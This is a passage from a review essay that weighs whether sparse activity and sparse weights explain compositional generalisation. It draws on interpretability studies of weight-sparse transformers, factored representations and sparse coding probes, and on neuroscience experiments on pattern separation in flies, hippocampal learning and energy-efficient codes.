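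A second circuit predicts whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It contains a clear detector for opening brackets, but it averages the detector's signal over the preceding text instead of counting brackets. After ten tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list, which begins with two opening brackets, and 0.1 for a flat list, which begins with one. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the nesting.

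Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, even without pruning. An unrelated bracket in an earlier comment could also make the model close a flat list twice. This circuit is small and easy to read, and its detector has a stable meaning, but it implements a shortcut rule. That counts against premise 3, the claim that symbolic concepts protect a learner from spurious correlations.

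These experiments mainly measure circuit size, which does not show whether sparse models handle new combinations better than dense ones. The failure on long lists is evidence about generalisation, but determining whether sparsity helped or hurt would require running the same test on a comparable dense model.

Sparse weights also make the models less capable. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to smaller circuits and better predictions. However, the researchers have had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, because they are so inefficient to train and run.

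A weight that has a clear role in one circuit may do something unrelated elsewhere. To find out how often a weight has a single role, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights from the feed-forward layers one at a time:

1. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed.
2. A language model wrote 100 candidate rules for where the weight matters, each of which could apply to at most half of the text.
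3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule did not apply had to undo no more than 25%.
4. They repeated the third step with the best rule on ten pieces of new text.

One weight, for instance, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted". The table shows how many of the nonzero weights passed reliably.

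| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse connections evidently make it more common for a weight to have one describable role, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack one. The study uses new text to test the descriptions, which provides little evidence about how the models themselves handle new combinations.

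### Fractured and factored representations

Two networks can give identical answers but differ in how well their parts could be reused for new tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The paper's ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent properties stay separate.

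GPT-3, a language model from 2020, provides a behavioural example. When asked how many things someone has with three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. Addition should not depend on what is being counted, so the model may have had separate mechanisms for the two cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors are harder to find in larger models, but argue that the underlying fractures could remain.

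Their main evidence comes from much smaller networks, each of which draws a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each unit's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, so a person can see what the unit contributes.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 variants should have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm changed both the weights and the wiring. One lineage ended in a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues copied this network's layout, gave the copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, until it drew the same skull.

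In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network has irregular patches in nearly every unit, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Changing its weights distorts the picture in ways that make no sense for a face.

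The difference between the evolved and trained networks remained when the researchers combined units in other ways and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might have neat features along directions that no single unit shows, as happens in superposition. But the evidence is mostly visual and covers only a few pictures. The evolved networks also had an advantage, since people tended to keep breeding pictures that varied in interesting ways, whereas gradient descent was used only to match the finished skull.

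### Which connections remain

The evolved networks are also unusually sparsely wired, so sparsity might explain their orderly parts. Do, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026). They first kept the evolved wiring and retrained the other weights from random values. The result was only partly orderly, so the wiring helped but was not enough.

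They then pruned an ordinary dense network by similarity. When two units in a layer had nearly the same pattern of activity across the picture, they removed one at random, retrained the rest and repeated the process. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, about 6% of the original number. Many of the remaining units showed clear, symmetrical shapes.

To score a network, the researchers slightly changed each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the resulting picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Similarity-based pruning scored between 0.05 and 0.28, depending on the picture and the training algorithm. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but scored zero on all three pictures, so the score depended on which weights remained, not only on how many.

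Even this modest success is not clearly due to connection sparsity. Similarity-based pruning removes whole units and keeps the connections between the surviving ones, so one could equally call the final network small and dense. The training algorithm also mattered. With the same number of weights, the best algorithm scored between three and four times as high as the worst.

Depth also had a strong effect. When the researchers added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at a particular depth for each picture. A single network trained to draw all three pictures lost its orderly parts, which is a serious problem for applying the method to large models with many tasks.

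The score has its own limits. A vision-language model can misjudge a distorted picture, and the result must depend partly on the size of the nudge to the weights. More importantly, a network can still draw a recognisable skull after a nudge but be unable to use the skull's parts in a new picture.

Do and colleagues also offer a theory that orderly solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions in wider networks. For a task with three parts and a network of the ideal size, their formula gives a share of at most 56%, but their table lists 0.26% for the same case. The theory is therefore less convincing than the measurements. In a separate test, small networks had to add up any selection of three striped patterns. Orderly solutions were most common at a width of six units and became rarer in wider networks. However, the training set contained all eight possible selections, so this experiment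 did not test new combinations either.

### Regularity as an alternative to sparsity

Two papers from November 2026 help separate sparsity from orderly structure. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether teaching a network something new about one part of a picture damages the rest. They trained skull networks, using only the pixels around the mouth, to open it in small steps and then close it, for 30 cycles. Networks trained by gradient descent gradually corrupted the rest of the face, while the evolved network kept it largely intact.

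A simpler case shows why this might happen. The function |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so a network can compute it with two ReLU units and one later weight that sets the slope on both sides. If the network then trains only on positive numbers, a change to that weight also changes the slope on the negative side. A network that fitted the two sides separately has no such shared weight. In the experiment, a network built by hand with the shared weight kept its shape on the negative side after repeated changes of slope, as long as the slope changed in small steps. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which did not fit its structure.

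Lehman and Stanley also checked whether the evolved networks did better simply because they were compact. Gradient-trained networks with the same wiring as the evolved ones, or with fewer weights, forgot more than the best large gradient-trained networks. A large network built to copy the evolved network's features forgot much less than the ordinary networks. Both results suggest that the features matter more than sparse connections. But adding spare units to an evolved network made it forget more, so a small network may help preserve good features once it has them.

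Training can also encourage regular features without making the network sparse. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They trained the main network to do its task while keeping the reconstruction error low. This penalises irregular patterns of activity, but a regular pattern can have every unit active.

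They tried the method on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with whole numbers from 0 to 96. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 problems. The other half paired familiar numbers in new ways, so this was a narrow test of compositional generalisation. With *weight decay* alone, which pulls all weights towards zero but need not make any exactly zero, the typical transformer needed 98,000 training steps to get 99% of the new problems right. Adding the best version of the compression method reduced this to 8,000.

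The transformers without compression also eventually reached 99%, so in this test the method sped up learning but did not enable a new ability. When Sheppard and colleagues applied the method to pictures, the quality of the features varied between random starting points. The arithmetic result still supports the version of premise 2 about short descriptions, since a pattern that compresses well has a short description, however many units it involves.

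### Factoring in ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers can also separate the parts of their data without any special pressure to do so. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, which did not show that the token was made from five symbols.

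To predict the next token, a model has to track the state of each of the five processes. It could track them jointly, with a separate dimension for nearly every combination of states. Each process has three states, so this takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Or it could track each process separately in two dimensions, for a total of ten. In the joint solution, 135 dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with ten in the separate solution.

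The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions. At the start of training, the directions it used for different processes overlapped heavily, but by the end they were nearly perpendicular. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. The directions were already separate in the network's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

Transformers were biased toward this solution even when it made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the processes become linked from the observer's point of view, and tracking them separately loses some information. The models still learned to track them separately within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later added dimensions to recover the lost information.

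This is good evidence against the claim that a network needs sparsity to represent independent factors. The researchers imposed no sparsity on the activations or weights. The network's code had few dimensions, but it was not sparse even when described in terms of its features, because every token used all five factors.

The result also seems to conflict with the fractured skull networks, perhaps because the data differed. A network trained on one skull gets no examples in which the mouth opens while the eyes stay the same, so its data doesn't show that they are separate parts. The five processes varied independently, and a model that treated them separately could describe far more sequences with far fewer dimensions. If this explanation is right, varied data may do more than sparse wiring to produce reusable parts. But the transformers were small, the data was artificial, and the main measurements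 concern the geometry of the activations and include no separate score for combinations withheld from training.

### Sparse codes and new combinations

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) withheld combinations of concepts to test whether one can tell which concepts are present in a network's activations when those concepts occur together for the first time. Their answer depends on superposition.

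The earlier two-unit network shows the problem. Its three features have directions A = (0.97, 0.26), B = (−0.71, 0.71) and C = (−0.26, −0.97). Suppose the training data contain A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the units, is trained to detect A. Adding the two units works perfectly on the training data.

| Features present | Activations | Sum of the two units |
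|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | (0.26, 0.97) | 1.23 |
| B and C (training) | (−0.97, −0.26) | −1.23 |
| A and C (new) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |

For the new pair, the sum falls exactly between the two training values, so the probe cannot determine whether A is present, even though A is at full strength. A method that is given the three directions can identify A by searching for at most two features, with no negative strengths, that add up to (0.71, −0.71). The only solution is A and C, both at full strength.

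This method, sparse coding, works because it assumes that few features are present at once. The assumption also greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if a network has a million possible concepts and 100 are present at a time, sparse coding can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical transformer's residual stream has around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for sparse coding but not for the linear method.

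The experiments used artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When given the true directions, sparse coding identified the target concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, regardless of the number of concepts. In practice nobody knows a network's true directions, so a method has to learn them from the activations. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the probe.

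Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, partly because their encoders learn a fixed procedure from the combinations in the training data. But replacing the encoder with sparse coding's slower search did not help much, because many of the autoencoder's learned directions were wrong. Extra training data did not correct them, although classical sparse coding learned the directions almost perfectly from a thousand examples in a test with 100 concepts.

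These results may explain the failures that Kantamneni and colleagues found when they built classifiers on sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder may be finding the wrong sparse description, even if a sparse description is the right kind to look for. Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose solving for each input's features separately and developing better ways to learn directions for very large numbers of concepts.

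This is the most direct support in these experiments for a link between sparsity and new combinations, but the artificial data were built from a few features at a time, as sparse coding assumes. The method also works from outside the network, recovering concepts from activations that stay dense throughout, so its success does not mean that the network itself can use those concepts in new combinations.

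The gains were small on real language models. Sparse coding on Gemma 2 2B averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight sets of texts, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. None of these tests withheld combinations of concepts, and according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark for natural language does.

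## Whether sparsity explains how brains generalise

The argument's conclusion is that sparsity helps explain why people generalise better than transformers. For this to be true, people must avoid the shortcuts that networks take, and they must do so partly because of the sparse codes in their brains.

### How well people avoid shortcuts

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a convolutional network to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of segments of coloured patches. Both its overall shape and a second feature, such as the colour of one segment, predicted its category. In one version of the task, the second feature was present in every training figure, but a fifth of the figures had no coherent shape.

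People relied on shape anyway. The researchers then showed them new figures that had the second feature but no coherent shape. People scored 18 to 24%, where guessing gives 20%, whether the second feature was the colour of a segment, the position of a patch or the size of the patches. The network relied almost entirely on the second feature. So did a network pre-trained to prefer shapes, even with every layer except the last frozen.

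People may have been unable to use the second feature, which would produce the same result as resisting a shortcut. In a follow-up, none of the figures had a coherent shape, so each group had only one useful feature to learn. Participants scored 99% when it was the colour of the whole figure, 52% when it was the size of the patches, 21% when it was the colour of one segment and 17% when it was a single patch. The network learned all four. Telling another group what to look for and showing each figure for three seconds instead of one made no clear difference. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that working memory is the limit, because a person has to take in five colours, work out which one matters and remember its category.

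People readily used a feature other than shape when it was easy to see. When the colour of the whole figure was as informative as its shape, 13 of 25 people relied on colour. When colour was more informative, 18 did. They generally learned one feature and ignored the other, much as Shah and colleagues' networks did. People and networks seem to differ mainly in which features they find easy. A preference for shape helps people only when shape is the more reliable feature. In this task the second feature was always right, so the network did well to use it.

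Animals and people sometimes learn false rules, much as networks do. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds began to repeat some action, such as turning in circles, that had probably preceded the food by chance. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, had learned a systematic correlation between the questioner's movements and the correct number of taps. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner made a slight, unconscious movement.

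People also often judge an argument by its content instead of its form. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. Participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A reasoner who applied rules to symbols regardless of their meaning would treat both kinds alike. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models make the same kind of error.

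Direct comparisons with transformers don't show a consistent human advantage. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted about 80% of new combinations correctly. So did a small transformer, which made similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni had trained it, without making it sparse, on a long series of puzzles in which the same words changed meaning, so it had to work out the meanings from a few examples each time.

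People and AI models can solve puzzles equally accurately while using different rules. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave both groups puzzles that require inferring how a grid of colours changes. OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text, but the rules it stated were based on surface details more often than people's were. This suggests that people were better at finding the intended concept, even where their scores were no higher, though later models may differ.

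### Pattern separation

Sparse codes are good at giving similar stimuli distinct representations, which neuroscientists call *pattern separation*. Suppose each neuron in a large population adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Suppose also that the totals follow a bell curve, and that the totals for two related stimuli have a correlation of 0.5 across neurons. Raising the threshold makes the code sparser and reduces the overlap, which is the share of neurons active for one stimulus that are also active for the other.

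| Neurons active | Overlap, unrelated stimuli | Overlap, related stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% |

If an animal learns to fear one stimulus by changing the synapses of the neurons that fired for it, the fear carries over to another stimulus depending on how many of those neurons also fire for the other one. When half of the neurons are active, the fear spreads to almost everything, but when 1% are active, little of it reaches even a related stimulus. The sparse code therefore protects memories from one another but weakens generalisation. Even at 1%, two related stimuli share 13 times as many active neurons as two unrelated ones, so a sensitive enough receiving cell could still respond to both related stimuli.

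### The experiment in flies

Fruit flies provide the best causal test of whether this matters for behaviour. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024) explain in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* that about 2,000 Kenyon cells receive smell signals from a smaller set of neurons that respond much more broadly. In one set of experiments, a smell activated 59% of the input neurons but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. Giving a fly an electric shock along with a smell weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to neurons that drive approach. The fly will then also avoid another smell that activates the same cells.

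Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, found that one large neuron in each half of the fly's brain, called APL, keeps the Kenyon cells quiet. The Kenyon cells excite APL, which inhibits them all in return. The researchers bred flies in which APL could make a protein that stops it from sending signals at 32 °C. At that temperature, most smells activated more Kenyon cells, and the activity patterns for different smells became more alike.

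They then tested 694 flies individually. Each fly received shocks while exposed to a mixture of two chemicals in a ratio of 4 to 1. It then chose between that mixture and either the same chemicals in a ratio of 1 to 4 or an unrelated smell. The genetic method randomly targeted neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons, so the researchers dissected every fly afterwards to see which. At 32 °C, flies with both neurons blocked were worse than the controls at telling the two mixtures apart, but did just as well with the unrelated smell. At 21 °C, the block was inactive and the groups did not differ.

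Lin and colleagues accept that blocking APL might harm learning in some way unrelated to sparseness. Ruling this out would require activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells and varying the sets' size and overlap, which was impossible at the time. Parnas and colleagues report that flies whose Kenyon cells have extra inputs, and so respond more often, are also worse at telling similar smells apart. This result, from a different manipulation, also suggests that sparseness matters.

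The results with the unrelated smell show that sparseness matters only because it reduces overlap. Blocking APL made the code for the shocked mixture denser in both tests, yet flies learned normally when the other smell still had its own distinct pattern. Partly reducing APL's inhibition, as earlier experimenters had done, strengthened the Kenyon cells' responses and could even improve learning about dissimilar smells.

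This experiment shows that sparse activity helps a brain treat similar things differently. A concept requires the opposite, since a person with the concept of a cow treats many different animals alike. Flies need to generalise too, because the same smell never activates exactly the same Kenyon cells twice. How much they generalise depends on their training. Fly larvae distinguish two similar smells if they were trained on both and only one came with a reward, but larvae trained on just one smell respond to the other in the same way.

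### How much activity is best

In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi calculated how sparse a population's activity should be to balance discrimination and generalisation. Their model neurons receive random mixtures of two sources of information, such as a picture and the current task, and fire if the total passes a threshold. A cell receiving their output has to respond differently to similar combinations (discrimination) but in the same way to noisy versions of one combination (generalisation). A sparser code improves discrimination but worsens generalisation. In all the realistic cases they analysed, the balance was best when each neuron responded to about 10% of the inputs.

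The table above shows why less activity can be worse. Two "related" stimuli could also be two noisy views of one object. With 1% of neurons active, 87% of the neurons that fire for the first view do not fire for the second. An optimum near 10% supports moderately sparse codes, but "generalisation" here means only recognising a noisy copy of something familiar, which is far easier than understanding a new combination of concepts.

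*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best level of sparsity also depends on what the brain has to learn. The model has a large layer of ReLU neurons with random input weights, and learning changes only the output weights. When the task was to sort random patterns into two categories, the best share of active neurons stayed below 10%, regardless of the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the number of input dimensions. When the output changed gradually with the input, as when a brain predicts where a moving arm will be next, a much denser code worked best.

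In a sparse code, learning from one example mainly changes how the network responds to very similar inputs. This is ideal for arbitrary facts such as telephone numbers, where knowing one doesn't help predict another, but inefficient when the examples follow a general rule. In Xie and colleagues' model, denser codes had the largest advantage when there were few training examples. This counts against the argument that sparsity explains why people learn general rules from little experience. The objection is limited because the model's features are random and fixed, whereas a brain that learns its features might find sparse ones that suit the rule. Xie and colleagues use their result to explain why granule cells in the cerebellum are often densely active in motor tasks while Kenyon cells are not.

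### Complementary learning systems

If no single code is best for both jobs, a brain could use two codes. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed this in 1995 in their theory of *complementary learning systems*. In their theory, the hippocampus immediately stores each event in a sparse code that keeps it distinct from other events. The cortex learns slowly, using overlapping codes that let it extract what many events have in common.

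The cortex has to learn slowly because its memories share synapses. Suppose someone who has learned that birds fly then sees a penguin. Large, immediate changes to those synapses would teach the person about penguins but damage what they know about robins. Small changes, mixed with reminders of other birds, let the cortex fit the exception into the general pattern. The hippocampus can store the memory of the penguin in the meantime and replay it to the cortex later.

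On this theory, sparse activity supports memory for particular events, and concepts come from denser activity. In the strong version that Roy describes, only dense codes can generalise and learn abstract concepts. This is nearly the opposite of premise 2, that sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts. Roy rejects the theory because he thinks no recordings have shown dense codes in the brain. That claim is hard to defend for the visual cortex, where Tang and colleagues' decoder needed the strongest 30 to 40% of responses to keep nearly all of its accuracy.

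The hippocampus seems to contribute to generalisation alongside the cortex. For example, someone can generalise from the facts that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara to infer that Ann is taller than Cara. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reports that damage to the hippocampus or nearby areas impairs several kinds of inference in rodents and people, while memory for the separate facts typically survives. If the cortex did all the generalising, damage to the hippocampus should spare these inferences too. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* also reports that hippocampal activity differed between correct and incorrect inferences in humans and mice.

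Researchers explain in two ways how the hippocampus helps the brain draw new conclusions from facts it has learned. The hippocampus may store the facts separately and combine them only when a question requires it, or it may link related facts as it learns them. The first explanation favours sparsity more, because codes with little overlap could then support new conclusions. However, the process that retrieves and combines the memories would produce those conclusions, and the sparse code would only keep the memories intact.

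### Abstraction and the geometry of activity

Researchers have also recorded populations of neurons and looked for concepts in the arrangement of their activity patterns. They use a version of the test for independent factors, in which a readout trained to tell red squares from blue squares must also tell red circles from blue circles. The readout will work on circles if the difference between the patterns for red and blue is about the same for every shape.

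Silvia Bernardi, Marcus Benna and colleagues reported such an arrangement at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) and in a full paper the next year. Monkeys learned how to respond to several pictures, and the researchers occasionally reversed the rules without signalling the change. Neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the frontal cortex represented several variables, including which rules applied, in a form that carried over to new conditions. A simulated network trained by backpropagation developed a similar geometry.

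In 2024, Courellis and colleagues used a similar task with neurosurgical patients. Of the four brain areas they recorded, only the hippocampus represented several variables at once in this form, and only after patients had learned to infer the current rule. The result was similar whether patients discovered the rule by trial and error or learned it from instructions. Hippocampal activity was presumably sparse both before and after learning, so sparsity alone cannot explain the change.

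A neuron can contribute to this kind of geometry without representing a single concept. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded neurons in people playing a virtual game in which they chased prey. The neurons had mixed selectivity, responding to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator as well as to the player's gaze. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* cites a proposal that some mixtures help generalisation more than others. If a neuron's firing is a weighted sum of several variables, each variable has the same effect whatever the others are, so a readout learned on some combinations can work on new ones. A neuron that responds only to a particular combination makes that combination easy to detect but helps less with new ones.

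*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two extreme kinds of neural code. In the first, neurons respond to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination, which makes every case easy to distinguish but generalises poorly. In the second, neurons respond to little besides what the task requires, which generalises better but makes some cases harder to distinguish. As monkeys learned a rule, their prefrontal activity moved from the first towards the second. The neurons mainly changed which variables they encoded, and one can describe that change without counting how many neurons were active.

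### Energy limits and separate factors

The best case for the argument comes from a theory about energy. Energy limits alone do not determine which pattern of activity represents which variable. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington and colleagues (2023) add two requirements: firing rates can't be negative, and later cells must be able to read each variable as a weighted sum of those rates. They prove that, when the variables are independent, the code that uses the least energy gives each variable its own neurons.

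Two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose they must represent two factors, u and v, each of which is either −1 or 1. A neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its lowest value at zero. The separate code is

n₁ = u + 1, n₂ = v + 1

and a mixed code is

n₁ = (u + v)/√2 + √2, n₂ = (u − v)/√2 + √2

A later cell can recover u and v equally well from either code, with weights of the same total size. But the mixed neurons need a higher baseline, because both factors can lower a neuron's activity at once. If energy is the sum of the squared activities, the separate code uses 4 units on average and the mixed code uses 6.

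The result depends on which combinations of factor values occur. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Will Dorrell and colleagues (2025) work out when it is better to represent factors in separate neurons. If each factor is zero whenever the other is −1 or 1, the mixed neurons need a baseline of only 1/√2.

| Combinations that occur | Energy, separate code | Energy, mixed code |
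|---|---|---|
| Both factors at −1 or 1, in every combination | 4 | 6 |
| One factor at −1 or 1, the other at 0 | 3 | 2 |

Separate neurons now use more energy than mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues use this idea to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, mixed information about place and reward in some experiments and separated it in others. The idea also implies that saving energy does not stop a learner from picking up a spurious correlation. According to the theory, an animal that only ever saw cows on grass would save no energy by representing the two separately.

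Beyeler and colleagues describe another effect of ruling out negative activity. If neurons could have negative activity, a population might represent a face as 10% of one standard face plus 20% of another minus 30% of a third. Without subtraction, a code has to build the face by adding pieces together, which favours pieces such as eyes, noses and mouths that many faces share.

A limit on energy can therefore lead to independent factors, one of the senses in which researchers call a concept symbolic. Sparse activity plays a modest part in this, since each neuron in the separate code above is active half of the time, as in a fully distributed code. The theory also applies to artificial networks, including some that Whittington and colleagues trained, because the activity of ReLU units can't be negative either and weight decay keeps weights small.

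The theory does identify a possible difference between brains and current transformers. Gated layers allow negative activations, and language models are rarely trained with a penalty on activity. An advocate could therefore predict that a transformer with non-negative units and an activity penalty would form more reusable features. Shai and colleagues' transformers learned to separate five factors without any such constraint, which is a reason for caution. But those transformers separated the factors by direction, while the theory explains why single neurons should represent single factors.

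### Other explanations

Any advantage people have in generalising may have little to do with sparsity, and could come from varied experience instead. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested this alternative on transformers in *Computational origins of shape perception*. Before training, their networks grouped objects by colour. The networks were then trained on videos from people's head-mounted cameras to give similar representations to frames less than a third of a second apart. After training, all but the smallest network grouped new objects by shape.

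The researchers had also altered the colours of most training images, which directly taught the networks to ignore colour, so they replaced these alterations with a simulated retina. This also helped the networks learn shape. Seeing an object from many angles mattered most. When the researchers limited where a simulated animal could look or move, networks trained on its views did not learn to group by shape.

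Innate structure could also explain how brains generalise. Chicks raised with a single object recognise things by shape soon after hatching, which some researchers take as evidence that shape perception is inborn. Pandey and colleagues trained networks with no built-in knowledge of shape on 80,000 simulated views from such a chick's enclosure, and the networks learned to group by shape. This weakens the case for inborn shape perception, but chicks may still have it, since the result shows only that it can be learned.

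People and animals can also choose their experiences. According to *The hippocampus as a generative model*, rats that have explored a maze can infer shortcuts and find new routes when old ones are blocked. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that children explore efficiently enough to explain how little data they need, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. It proposes instead that brains generalise well because they are heavily overparameterised.

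Of the rival explanations, replay is the most compatible with sparse activity. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus uses a sparse code to keep memories of separate events distinct. It can then replay them in a mixed order, and the cortex gradually learns what they share. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* links the appearance of such a map to consolidation, the slow process that stabilises memories after learning. If replay explains how brains generalise, sparse activity would help people form concepts even if the concepts themselves had dense codes. A transformer needs this help less during training because engineers shuffle different kinds of examples together in its data.
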